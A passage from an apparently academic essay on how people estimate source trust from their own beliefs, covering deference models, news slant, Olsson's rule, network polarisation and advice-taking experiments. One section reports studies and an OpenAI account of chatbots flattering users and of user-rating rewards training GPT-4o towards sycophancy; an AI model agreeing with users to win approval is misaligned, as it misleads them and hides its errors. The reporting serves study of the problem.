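which requires $a$ to be at least 0.219. She becomes overconfident because no lower figure fits what she has seen.

More informative outlets raise the minimum. If some outlet's reports consist only of truth and slant, with no random error, the minimum rises to $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, or 0.25 in the example. Suppose she had never considered a higher accuracy than that, so she settles on 0.25. She then gives the most trust, 1, to a source that mixes truth and slant in the same proportions as her own thinking, with accuracy 0.8 and bias 0.6. A perfectly accurate source correlates with her at 0.2, so she gives it a trust of 0.8 and regards it as biased against her side.

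An unbiased reader never has to make this adjustment, and no reader in the model is ever forced to underrate herself. A reader who raises her opinion of herself trusts all outlets less by the same factor, because she divides by a larger number. She then overrates like-minded outlets somewhat less, but their ranking doesn't change.

### Sources that adapt to the listener

A like-minded outlet pleases only readers who share its leanings, whereas a sycophantic source can please everyone. Suppose the engineer has read her gauge and asks a technician to check the tank with his own. Both gauges have an error variance of 1, and their errors are independent. The technician knows what her gauge showed. Instead of reporting his own reading $s$, he reports a mixture that gives her reading $x$ a share $L$:

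$$r = (1-L)\,s + L\,x.$$

The gap between his report and her reading is $(1-L)(s-x)$. Since the average squared difference between the two original readings is 2, the average squared gap is $2(1-L)^2$. The engineer doesn't know about the mixing, so she subtracts her own error variance as usual and concludes that his is

$$\hat\sigma^2 = 2(1-L)^2 - 1.$$

The true error variance of his report is $(1-L)^2 + L^2$. The next table compares the two.

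| Share of her reading, $L$ | Variance she infers | Precision she infers | True precision of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.293 | 0 | infinite | 1.7 |

At a share of 0.2, the technician's report seems more than twice as precise as it really is. At about 0.29, it seems perfectly precise. If he defers more than that, the inferred variance becomes negative, and she can tell that at least one of her assumptions is wrong.

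The true precision rises too, since averaging two independent readings cancels some of the error. A third person with no gauge would be right to prefer the mixed report to the technician's original reading. But the engineer already has her own reading, so the mixed report gives her no information beyond his original one. If she knew that $L$ was 0.2, she could remove her reading's contribution, recover his reading exactly, and average the two with equal weight. Her error variance would then be 0.5, the lowest possible with these two gauges.

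Because she doesn't know that his report partly copies her own reading, she gives it 78% of the weight. Her final estimate is actually 62.5% his reading and 37.5% hers. This is close to an equal split, and its error variance is 0.53. The main harm is that she is overconfident, since she believes the variance is 0.22. But if she has to choose between him and an honest colleague whose gauge has a precision of 2, she will also choose the worse source. She will estimate the colleague's precision correctly but prefer the technician, whose precision she estimates at 3.6. Her error variance will then be 0.53, whereas with the colleague it would have been 0.33.

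When her own evidence is weak, he needs less flattery to seem precise, just as weak evidence magnifies shared bias. If her gauge had an error variance of 9 and his still had a variance of 1, the average squared gap would be $10(1-L)^2$, and she would subtract 9 to estimate his error variance. He would then seem perfect if he gave her reading a share of only 5%. Most of the gap she expects comes from her own errors, so a small reduction in it can hide all the error she would otherwise attribute to him. A worse technician would need to defer more. If the variances were reversed, he would have to give her reading a share of 68% to seem perfect.

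### When flattery pays

The technician might defer to the engineer out of politeness, but she can also give him a financial reason to defer. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argued that workers learn to echo their supervisors when firms judge performance subjectively, which firms do to motivate workers when they have no objective measure to reward. *Why Yes Men*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, outlines the basic model. A boss has a rough estimate of some number she wants to know, and a worker can get a better estimate with effort. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only base the worker's pay on how close his answer is to hers.

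Suppose the engineer pays the technician a bonus that shrinks with the squared gap between their figures. The best answer for him is then his best forecast of her figure. If he has no idea what she thinks, that forecast is his own reading, so he reports honestly and gains by reading the gauge carefully. Now suppose he picks up a hint of her opinion, and the hint is her figure plus a random error with variance $h$. His own reading predicts her figure with an error variance of 2, since both gauges contribute. Weighting the two by precision, he gives the hint a share of

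$$L = \frac{2}{2+h}.$$

Even a vague hint, with $h = 8$, produces a share of 0.2. With a perfect hint the share is 1, so he repeats her opinion and has no reason to look at his gauge.

An engineer who expects this can only partly correct for it, because she knows her own figure but not the error in the hint he received. When she subtracts what she thinks he added, she recovers his reading with an error variance of 1.5 instead of 1, so some of his information is lost. Prendergast concluded that firms may do better to give up incentive pay to keep their workers honest, and that the urge to conform leads firms to centralise decisions. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that firms face this trade-off, showing that an optimally designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reports. Their objection concerns how the worker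 is paid and does not affect Prendergast's point about rewarding closeness alone.

News outlets have a similar incentive even without a contract, because readers who think well of them keep reading. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro modelled this in 2006, and Gentzkow and colleagues describe the mechanism as closely related to their own. An example shows when slanting the news benefits an outlet. A reader thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true. She thinks there is a one-in-three chance that an outlet is excellent and always gets the facts right. Otherwise it is ordinary, and its reporters are right 80% of the time. She expects outlets to print what their reporters find.

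The reader raises her estimate of the chance that the outlet is excellent from 33% to 36% if it prints that the claim is true, and lowers it to 28% if it prints that the claim is false. So an ordinary outlet whose reporters have found the claim to be false can protect its reputation by printing the opposite, if the truth never comes out. If the truth does come out, a correct story raises her estimate to 38%, and an incorrect one lowers it to zero. Given what its reporters found, the outlet should think the claim 63% likely to be false. With these numbers, it does better to print the finding if the truth comes out for at least 43% of stories, and otherwise to print what the reader already believes.

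The reader in this example is naive. Suppose instead that she knows ordinary outlets are tempted to slant their news, and that the truth never comes out. A story that agrees with her then raises her estimate of the outlet less, so outlets gain less by publishing one. They stop adding slant once they suppress about a fifth of the findings that contradict her. At that point, her estimate of the outlet is 33% whether its story agrees with her or not. She no longer overrates outlets that agree with her, but she still doesn't see the findings they suppress.

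Competition can help or hurt, depending on whether it makes the truth more likely to emerge. In the 2006 model, rival outlets can reduce slant because they may expose each other's mistakes. In the later model by Gentzkow and colleagues, the truth never emerges, and competition makes matters worse. A monopolist with equal numbers of conservative and liberal readers chooses to be perfectly accurate and neutral, because any slant would lose it as much trust on one side as it gained on the other. Once enough rivals can enter cheaply, some choose the bias that each group trusts most. For readers with accuracy 0.2 and biases of 0.15 and −0.15, disagreement rises from zero to 0.36, on a scale where 1 means the two groups hold perfectly opposite beliefs. Each outlet sets its bias once, without adapting to individual readers, and readers choose among the outlets.

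### Chatbots that agree with their users

An AI chatbot can adapt to each user, since people usually reveal what they think when they ask for advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; peer-reviewed version with a further experiment, 2026) tested how often chatbots take the user's side and whether people trust them more when they do. Across 11 language models, the chatbots endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every writer to be at fault, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of the posts on average. These figures describe models tested from March to August 2025.

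In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In another, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot's competence and dependability ("performance trust") and its honesty and integrity ("moral trust").

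Participants who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated it 8% higher on performance trust and 9% higher on moral trust than the other group rated the critical one. They rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again. They also became about 25% more certain that they had been right in the quarrel. In the imagined quarrels, agreement raised both kinds of trust by 6%. In the added experiment, the researchers told some of the 801 participants that the reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but agreement raised trust here too.

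These results fit belief-based estimation, though they don't prove that people were doing it. By Olsson's rule, someone who believes she behaved well should think better of an adviser who agrees, but she may also think better of the adviser simply because she enjoys the approval. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people judged algorithms fairer when the outcome favoured them, and their own experiments can't separate the two explanations. They also compared agreement only with disapproval. When they tried neutral replies, participants often read them as approval, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from agreement raising trust and how much from criticism lowering it. All the participants lived in the United States, and they rated the chatbot after a single exchange.

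There is better evidence that people failed to notice the flattery. In the 2025 paper, Cheng and colleagues report that participants called the agreeable chatbot "objective", "fair" or free from bias about as often as they did the critical one. The engineer in the earlier example makes the same mistake when she treats the technician's report as an independent reading. If people had recognised the agreement as deference, they could have discounted it. In the experiment that varied the supposed author, agreement also affected people's views of the quarrel more when they thought the adviser was objective.

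User ratings can build this tendency into a chatbot's training. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which one or more reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

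The thumbs-up works much like the engineer's bonus. A user who asks for advice often can't check the answer, so her rating depends partly on whether it matches what she already thought. Training then favours answers that match, even if no one at the company intends to flatter her. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not blame the ratings alone. It says that each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases. In its first statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

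The same weakness affected the tests that OpenAI ran before the release. It gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users who had the old one. The users seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It has since promised to add such tests and to block a release over testers' doubts, even when the user data look good.

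## How an early error survives contrary reports

The newspaper readers misjudged outlets because their own readings leaned the same way on every issue. One wrong belief at the start can cause similar errors. Suppose the juror is 90% sure that the defendant was at the scene (claim $h$), but the defendant was somewhere else. The witness knows this and denies $h$ every time a lawyer asks. The juror's trust in the witness again starts from Beta(2,1), and no video ever turns up to show whether $h$ is true.

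### Three correct denials

The table follows the juror through five denials. It compares Olsson's rule, applied after each denial, with exact Bayesian inference and with holding her trust fixed at two-thirds.

| Denials | Belief in $h$, Olsson's rule | Trust, Olsson's rule | Belief in $h$, exact | Trust, exact | Belief in $h$, fixed trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.667 | 0.900 | 0.667 | 0.900 |
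| 1 | 0.818 | 0.545 | 0.818 | 0.545 | 0.818 |
| 2 | 0.789 | 0.468 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.692 |
| 3 | 0.810 | 0.410 | 0.692 | 0.487 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.860 | 0.358 | 0.643 | 0.490 | 0.360 |
| 5 | 0.917 | 0.311 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.220 |

Under Olsson's rule, the second denial lowers her trust in the witness below one half. She now thinks he is wrong more often than right, so his third denial raises her belief in $h$. After the fifth, she is surer of $h$ than she was before he first spoke. Although the witness has been right every time, after the tenth denial she is more than 99% sure of $h$, which is false.

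Her belief and her trust both fall at first, and the outcome depends on which reaches one half first. If her belief had started at 75%, two denials would have brought it down to 50% while her trust was still 0.575. A third would have lowered it to 42.5%. From then on, the witness would have been agreeing with her, and her trust in him would have risen.

Exact inference avoids this trap. If $h$ is true, the witness has been wrong $n$ times in a row, and if $h$ is false, he has been right $n$ times in a row. Averaging over the Beta(2,1) distribution gives the probability of each:

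$$\int_0^1 (1-x)^n\,2x\,dx = \frac{2}{(n+1)(n+2)}, \qquad \int_0^1 x^n\,2x\,dx = \frac{2}{n+2}.$$

The denials are therefore $n+1$ times as probable if $h$ is false, and her belief after $n$ of them should be

$$P(h \mid n\ \text{denials}) = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1(n+1)}.$$

This gives 0.692 after three denials and 0.5 after eight. It keeps falling towards zero, though slowly, and takes 80 denials to reach 10%.

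Trust falls slightly below one half under exact inference too, yet the fourth denial still lowers her belief because she estimates the witness's reliability separately for each possibility. If $h$ is false, he has been right three times, and his expected reliability is 5/6. If $h$ is true, he has been wrong three times, and it is 2/6. A fourth denial therefore has a probability of 5/6 if $h$ is false and 4/6 if $h$ is true, so it is still evidence against $h$. The trap arises because Olsson's rule merges the two estimates into a single figure for trust and then treats that figure as independent of whether $h$ is true.

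The shortcut also makes the order of reports matter. The juror's belief ends at 0.865 if the witness first asserts $h$ and then denies it, but at 0.844 if he denies it first. Under exact inference or fixed trust, her belief returns to 0.9 in either order. Merdes and colleagues find it hard to see this dependence on order as rational, and they call an agent that updates this way a naive Bayesian.

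They also doubt that anyone could do better in practice, because they think finding the exact answer would require remembering every past report and recomputing everything from the original assumptions after each new one. A single claim requires less than that, since the juror only needs to store her belief and two distributions for the witness's reliability, one for each possible answer. But a real source makes many claims, and the number of possible combinations of answers doubles with each claim the juror has not settled.

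### When exact inference also gets stuck

The witness above never made a mistake. Suppose instead that his reliability is 0.9 and that he makes thousands of independent statements about $h$, nine-tenths of them denials. Two explanations fit equally well. Either $h$ is false and he is right 90% of the time, or $h$ is true and he is wrong 90% of the time. Further statements can't separate them, so the juror's odds settle at a value that depends only on where she started:

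$$\frac{P(h)}{P(\text{not } h)} \to \frac{0.9 \times \tau(0.1)}{0.1 \times \tau(0.9)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 1.8} = 1.$$

She ends at 50% and stays there. Another juror who had the same opinion of the witness but started out only 10% sure of $h$ would end at about 1%. The two will never agree, even though they have heard the same statements and made no calculation errors.

Merdes and colleagues warn that under exact inference, an estimator's initial assumptions about reliability continue to affect her conclusions however much evidence arrives. In this example, so does her initial belief in the claim. Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz proved a more general result in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (2016). Earlier theorems showed that people who see enough of the same evidence come to agree, provided they know how the evidence relates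 to the truth. Acemoglu and his co-authors showed that even a very small uncertainty about that relation can leave them with large and permanent disagreements.

The juror could correct her early error if she could rule out that the witness is usually wrong. Her distribution for the witness's reliability would then be zero below one half, only one of the two explanations would remain possible, and enough statements would lead her to the truth. Bovens and Hartmann make such an assumption in their model, where the worst source answers at random. However, an estimator who makes this assumption will believe a consistent liar.

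### The same shortcut in active inference

Active-inference agents usually store their beliefs about hidden states separately from the counts that describe a channel and treat the two as independent, which is called a *factorised* approximation. In the update rule that Çatal and colleagues set out, for example, an agent adds up three messages: one from its earlier belief, one from its own observation and one from its partner. The counts determine how strongly each observation affects the belief. Nothing in the rule reflects the fact that the counts would be different if the belief were false.

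An agent that also learns its counts can therefore fall into the juror's trap. Suppose it starts with counts of 2 for right answers and 1 for wrong ones, and revises them after each denial. If it interprets messages using its average reliability, its belief falls from 0.9 to 0.818 and then 0.789 after the first two denials, but the third raises it to 0.803. Çatal and colleagues' rule instead averages the logarithm of the likelihood, which gives the early denials more force. The belief then falls to about 0.71 before the fourth denial raises it.

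Reconsidering all three denials together doesn't solve the problem if the agent still keeps belief and counts separate. It adjusts each in turn until neither changes, and can end up either 99% sure of $h$ and thinking the witness unreliable, or 3% sure of $h$ and thinking him reliable. An agent that starts from 0.9 reaches the first result. The exact answer of 0.692 lies between the two because it gives some weight to both.

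Delaying trust updates can help. If the agent interprets all three denials at its original trust of 0.667 before updating its counts, its belief drops to 0.529 and its trust falls only to 0.569. Three more denials then take its belief to 0.33. An implementation that learns at the end of each episode would work this way, so it would be less prone to the trap than one that learns after every message. The agent's own observations also help if they are good enough to correct its belief before it scores the source.

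### Using a report twice

Olsson's rule weighs each report by the trust the juror had before she heard it. People may instead use what an expert has just said to revise their opinion of his credibility, and then use the revised opinion to weigh that same statement. Hsiaw and Cheng call this mistake *pre-screening* in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*.

The first denial lowers the juror's trust in the witness from 0.667 to 0.545. If she then weighs that same denial at 0.545, her belief in $h$ falls only to 0.882, when it should fall to 0.818. An assertion of $h$, which agrees with her, raises her trust to 0.737, and if she weighs the assertion at that level, her belief rises to 0.962 instead of 0.947. So the error appears with the first report, when Olsson's rule is still exact.

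Using the same reports twice can also undo the benefit of exact inference. If she works out the correct distribution for the witness's reliability after three denials, then uses it as her starting point to judge the same three denials again, her belief in $h$ comes out at 90.4%. That is slightly higher than where she began, and it should be 69%.

Hsiaw and Cheng use this mistake, pre-screening, to explain why people who disagree about the economy, climate science or medicine often disagree about the experts too. Their model predicts that first impressions of an expert's credibility cause long-lasting disagreement, that too little trust is hard to repair, and that two people who meet the same experts in a different order will reach different conclusions. Olsson's rule makes a similar prediction about order, so an order effect would not show which mistake someone was making. The two differ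 on the first report from a new source, where only pre-screening leads to an error.

### What updating trust gains and costs

How often the trap matters depends on how often estimators start out wrong and how reliable their sources are. Hahn and colleagues tested this in 2018 with a simulated agent that receives ten reports from one source about one claim. They varied both the source's true reliability and the *base rate* (the proportion of cases in which the claim is true) from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. For each combination, they ran the simulation 1,000 times and measured the squared difference between the agent's final belief and the truth.

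One version of the agent updated its trust by Olsson's rule, starting from Beta(2,1), while another kept its trust fixed at 0.66. When both began undecided about the claim, they were almost equally accurate, though the updating agent did slightly worse with highly reliable sources. Merdes and colleagues repeated the test with a step-by-step version of Bovens and Hartmann's model and got nearly the same results.

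Neither agent could cope with a source that was usually wrong. Olsson's rule can represent such a source, but an agent that starts out undecided can judge the source only by its consistency. If a liar says "no" ten times, the first "no" makes the agent lean towards "no", and the other nine then seem to confirm both the claim and the liar's honesty. Starting with a trust of exactly one half would not help, because the agent would then learn nothing from the source.

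Results improved when the researchers gave the agents the true base rate as their starting belief. The updating agent's trust then came close to the source's real reliability, at least where the claim was nearly always true or nearly always false, and it handled unreliable sources better than the agent with fixed trust. This is the most favourable finding for belief-based estimation in these studies, and it makes sense because an agent with a well-founded belief has a decent standard for judging sources.

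However, good estimates of trust did not always lead to accurate beliefs. With extreme base rates and highly reliable sources, the updating agent did worse than the agent with fixed trust, and worse than it did without the base rate. Merdes and colleagues explain that the updating agent's expectations were so strong that it practically ignored the reports.

In the juror's example, suppose defendants like this one are at the scene in 90% of cases and the witness is always right. In the 90% of cases where $h$ is true, ten assertions make the juror almost certain that it is true. In the other 10%, $h$ is false, but ten denials still make her almost certain that it is true. Her average squared error is about 0.10, slightly worse than the 0.09 she would get by ignoring the witness and always saying 90%. With trust fixed at 0.66, she would be close to the truth in every case.

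Because accuracy after ten reports could hide differences in how fast agents learn, von Sydow and colleagues tracked agents' beliefs over 50 steps in networks of 50 agents. The claim was always true. At each step an agent had a 10% chance of receiving a report from the world. An agent more than 80% sure that the claim was true or false had a 25% chance of telling its neighbours. Each communicating agent also had a "shadow", a copy that got the same reports from the world but never heard from other agents.

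With a reliability of 0.66, communicating agents that updated their trust approached the truth fastest at first. After about 20 steps they were clearly ahead of communicating agents with fixed trust, and both groups were ahead of the shadows. Later the fixed-trust agents overtook the updating agents. In some runs the updating agents had split into lasting camps, because those on the wrong side had come to distrust their neighbours and treated contrary reports as support for their own view. With very reliable sources, the updating agents did not split and reached the truth sooner.

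Von Sydow and colleagues argue that isolated agents with fixed trust would be more accurate in the very long run, because their beliefs do not affect how they weigh evidence. They did not run the simulation long enough to show this. They also disagree among themselves about how much the early advantage is worth. Quickly becoming confident that there is a tiger in the forest might save someone's life. But the same process also makes agents quickly confident when they are wrong, and the study's measure, the plain distance from the truth, penalises such errors less than squared distance would.

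### Polarisation in networks

Hahn and colleagues examined the camps more closely in 2024, in networks of 30, 60 and 90 agents. All agents began undecided, and the claim was true in 60% of runs. Reports from the world had a reliability of 0.55, 0.66 or 0.75. The researchers ran each combination 100 times for 50 steps, with and without communication, and with Olsson's rule or a fixed trust of 0.66. They counted a network as polarised if, at the end, at least one agent was more than 99.9% sure the claim was true and at least one other was more than 99.9% sure it was false.

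Again, updating trust made surprisingly little difference to accuracy, but it did produce polarisation. When agents never communicated, no networks with fixed trust polarised, but some with updated trust did. Communication increased polarisation whether trust was fixed or updated, and communicating and updating trust together could increase it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Larger networks polarised more often but were not systematically less accurate.

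Part of the contrast between isolated agents with fixed trust and those that update their trust comes from the strict cut-off. With trust fixed at 0.66, an agent needs eleven more reports on one side than on the other to pass 99.9%, but an isolated agent receives only about five reports in a 50-step run. An agent that updates its trust can pass 99.9% after seven consistent reports. Isolated agents with fixed trust were therefore unlikely to become extremists. But Hahn and colleagues also measured the widest gap in belief between neighbouring groups of agents, which does not depend on the cut-off, and found the same overall pattern.

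Communication mattered much more than the method for setting trust. An agent treats every statement from a neighbour as new, independent evidence, even when the neighbour is repeating itself or passing back what the agent told it. An agent that becomes confident early may repeat its opinion about a dozen times in a run, more than twice the number of reports its listener gets from the world. A few misleading reports at the start can then lead a whole neighbourhood to a false belief.

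When the researchers broke up tight clusters by replacing local links with random ones, agents with fixed trust polarised somewhat less, but agents that updated their trust showed no real change. An agent with fixed trust can't distrust anyone, so it needs like-minded neighbours to maintain a minority view. Agents that updated their trust could maintain one by discounting the agents who disagreed.

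These simulated agents had no preferences about what to believe. Hahn and colleagues conclude that people may come to firmly believe a falsehood through bad luck in what they heard first, without any emotional attachment to it. Their results show that this is possible, but not how much real polarisation it explains. The agents dealt with only one claim, and all started with the same beliefs and the same trust.

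### Echo chambers in active inference

Agents in the 2024 study could not choose whom to listen to, but in Albarracin and colleagues' model of social media, each agent chooses at every step which neighbour's posts to read. It can't see its neighbours' beliefs, so it infers them from their posts while also forming its own belief about which of two competing ideas is true.

Albarracin and colleagues model active-inference agents that seek out like-minded people. Such agents prefer actions that they expect to teach them something, which would seem to draw them towards people who might challenge their views, but the likelihood in this model assumes that like-minded people provide better information. Those sources therefore have higher precision from the start, so the agent expects to learn most by reading them and updates its beliefs more when it does.

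The agents form echo chambers, and once they are fairly certain, their minds are very hard to change. They can also develop habits, where reading a neighbour often makes them more likely to read that neighbour again, even after circumstances change. The model assumes that people favour agreement, so it can show what follows from that preference but not why people would have it. Under Olsson's rule, an agent acquires a similar preference by scoring sources against its own beliefs.

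*The nature of beliefs and believing* offers a reason for the preference. Belonging to a group brings resources and easier coordination, and changing a deeply held belief has drawbacks, so individuals give more weight to evidence from people who seem to share their view of the world. That explains why agreeing with one's group might be useful, but it doesn't show that the group is right.

*The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) analyses how to choose evidence when deciding between two hypotheses. It finds that, under particular conditions, some bias towards confirming evidence gives the lowest expected error and also reduces the memory needed. This result is about which evidence to collect, so it doesn't support trusting a source less because its report was unwelcome.

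### Sharing observations instead of conclusions

Çatal and colleagues found that echo chambers can also form among agents that never revise their trust and have no preference for agreement. When their agents search for an object, each treats its partner's belief about the location as an observation. That belief already includes the partner's earlier opinion, so a receiver that started with the same opinion counts it twice.

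The error compounds quickly. Suppose two agents both think it 55% likely that the object is in the left of two rooms, and neither learns anything new. Each exchange doubles their log-odds, so their belief rises to 60%, 69%, 83% and then 96%. In one of Çatal and colleagues' simulations, two agents began by leaning slightly towards one of two possible locations for the object. They grew steadily more confident, even though the researchers had restricted their movement so that they couldn't gather evidence about where it was.

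In another simulation, four agents began with a strong belief in the wrong location. All of them eventually went there and did not see the object, but they still could not rule the location out. Çatal and colleagues call this *self-doubt*. Given the accuracy of its sensor, an agent that looks and sees nothing should divide its odds for that location by four. With two possible locations, three partners who each report 90% confidence in the wrong one would multiply those odds by 729. Their reports far outweigh the agent's own observation, even though the partners may have no evidence beyond the belief all four started with.

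The proposed remedy is *likelihood sharing*, in which each agent reports only what its latest observation implies about the object's location, not its earlier beliefs. The receiver can then treat the report as an extra observation. In the two-room example, agents with nothing new to report would stay at 55%. When Çatal and colleagues repeated their two simulations with likelihood sharing, both problems disappeared.

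They also compared the methods over every combination of starting positions and object locations, five times each. Agents that shared likelihoods found the object about as often as agents that shared beliefs, and both groups did better than agents that did not communicate. Sharing likelihoods therefore prevented serious failures in situations designed to produce them, but did not improve the average success rate on this task compared with sharing beliefs.

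Likelihood sharing also requires the sender to separate what it observed from what it already believed. Each observation must count only once, even if several agents pass it on, and the receiver has to know how accurate it was. Çatal and colleagues gave every agent the same sensor and the correct model of it, so the receivers never had to estimate a partner's precision. Without such a model, a receiver would still have to estimate the sender's precision, even if the sender reported only what it observed.

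## Experiments on people and language models

Olsson's rule and its rival both predict that an implausible claim lowers trust in the person who makes it. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn, Olsson and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people react this way. Participants read short texts on everyday topics and were never told whether any claim was true. In one text, a man named Michael recommends either drinking plenty of fluids or taking Valium for a severe cough. Some participants read that he was a clinical nurse specialist, and others that he was a drug addict.

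In one experiment, 131 people, recruited largely through email lists at Lund University, rated each source's reliability from 0 to 10 before and after reading its claim. Expected claims raised the rating by 0.45 points on average (effect size 0.49), and unexpected claims lowered it by 1.12 (−0.82). The effect size is the average change divided by its spread across participants. In a repeat of the experiment with 79 online workers, expected claims again raised the rating, by 0.51 (0.56), but unexpected claims lowered it by only 0.2 (−0.18), too little to tell whether the drop was real.

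The online workers may have found the unexpected claims less surprising. In companion experiments with nearly the same materials, participants initially rated these claims' convincingness at 2.96 out of 10 on average in the first sample and 4.31 in the online one. If we treat these ratings as rough probabilities, Olsson's rule predicts a drop in trust only about a third as large online.

The companion experiments also tested whether people treat an unreliable source's testimony as evidence for the opposite, which Olsson's rule allows and Bovens and Hartmann's model does not. Participants rated a claim, learned who had made it, and rated it again. Unreliable sources lowered belief by 0.72 points among 99 people in the first sample and by 1.73 among 79 online workers (effect sizes −0.49 and −1.08). Collins and colleagues interpret this as support for Olsson's rule. However, participants gave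 their first rating without knowing the source, so they may have imagined an ordinary, well-informed speaker. If so, learning that the claim came from a drug addict would lower their belief even if they thought his testimony was not evidence for or against it.

In a final experiment, 416 online workers rated how convincing they found a neutral claim, such as that a new medicine prevents heart attacks. Some had first read an expected or unexpected claim from the same person. The researchers never asked about reliability. Participants found the neutral claim 0.64 points more convincing after an expected claim than after an unexpected one (effect size 0.38). Those who had read no earlier claim rated it nearly the same as those who had read an expected one, so most of the difference seems to come from a penalty for the unexpected claim. That would fit Olsson's rule, under which surprising reports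 change trust more, but the evidence for the penalty alone did not meet the researchers' threshold.

### Advisers judged without feedback

Collins and colleagues measured how trust changed but not whether it became more accurate, because their sources were fictional characters with no real record. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020) used a task in which the researchers could set each adviser's accuracy. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and judged which box contained more. They stated their confidence, heard a virtual adviser's opinion, and could then revise their answer. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants' first answers were right about 70% of the time.

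Pescetelli and Yeung proposed that people without feedback use an *agreement-in-confidence* heuristic. If someone is 90% sure of her answer, she gives an adviser who agrees with her a credit of 0.9 and one who disagrees a credit of 0.1. Olsson's rule would use her belief after hearing the advice. For the juror, that gave credits of 0.947 and 0.182, so the heuristic gives both advisers slightly less credit.

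Weighting by confidence helps because agreement on a guess gives no information about the adviser. Suppose a participant is certain and right on half the questions and guesses on the other half. An independent adviser who is right 80% of the time will agree with her on 65% of all the questions, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 55%. If she counts only the questions she was certain about, the figures are 80% and 60%. If she counted all agreements equally, she would need to answer about 2.4 times as many questions to tell the two advisers apart as reliably.

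In the first experiment, 46 participants each met four advisers whose errors were independent of their own. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers. Pescetelli and Yeung measured trust through ratings of each adviser and through *influence*, the change in a participant's confidence after hearing the advice.

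Accurate advisers had more influence in both groups. They also got higher ratings overall, with accuracy accounting for about 8% of the variation in ratings (generalised eta squared of 0.079). The researchers found no reliable difference between the groups, but when they analysed the ratings of the group without feedback separately, the effect of accuracy was not statistically significant (0.06, $p = 0.07$). With 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit of feedback. It shows that people can learn something about independent advisers without feedback, but not that they learn as well as people who get it.

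### When agreement and accuracy come apart

The second experiment, with another 46 participants, separated agreement from accuracy. The computer chose each adviser's answer according to whether the participant's own first answer was right. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the advisers' designed response rates, show how likely a participant's first answer was to be right after the adviser agreed or disagreed. Before the advice, that probability was 70%.

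| Adviser's accuracy | Agreement with participant | Chance participant was right if adviser agrees | Chance if adviser disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 81% | 25% |
| 80% | 60% | 92% | 38% |
| 60% | 80% | 69% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 63% |

The adviser in the third row often agrees with the participant but is almost useless. Its agreement should make her very slightly less confident, because it agrees more often when she is wrong than when she is right. The adviser in the second row agrees less often, but mostly disagrees when she is wrong.

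Without feedback, participants rated advisers by agreement (effect size 0.18) and showed no detectable sensitivity to accuracy. With feedback, accuracy affected the ratings most (0.20), although agreement still raised them (0.06).

The results for influence were slightly different. Without feedback, agreement had the larger effect (0.06), but accurate advisers also had somewhat more influence (0.02, with $p = 0.05$). The confidence heuristic could explain the effect of accuracy. People are usually less sure when they are wrong, so an adviser who disagrees mainly with their mistakes loses less credit than one who disagrees with answers they are sure of.

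In the third experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung tested confidence directly by giving 48 participants three advisers with the same accuracy and overall rate of agreement. When participants were right, the "bias-sharing" adviser agreed with them 80% of the time if they were confident and 60% if they were unsure. The "anti-bias" adviser did the reverse, and the unbiased adviser agreed 70% of the time regardless of their confidence.

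Participants without feedback rated the bias-sharing adviser highest, as the heuristic predicts. Its lead over the unbiased adviser was clear (0.98 standard deviations), but its lead over the anti-bias adviser was less certain (0.53, with $p = 0.07$ on a one-sided test). The heuristic also predicts that the anti-bias adviser will come last, but the unbiased one did. Participants with feedback rated the anti-bias adviser highest, which makes sense because support is most useful when someone is unsure.

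People without feedback use agreement as a proxy for accuracy, which misleads them when an adviser shares their errors. There is some evidence that they weight agreement by confidence, but it depends on small samples and one comparison that came out differently than predicted.

Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated two groups of agents who used the heuristic and started with opposite biases. The biases persisted when feedback was scarce and agents chose advisers they trusted. When agents chose advisers at random, the biases faded even without feedback. But the groups' biases lay on either side of the truth, so mixing them pulled everyone towards it. Mixing would not have this effect in a population whose biases all leaned the same way.

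### Wishes and feedback

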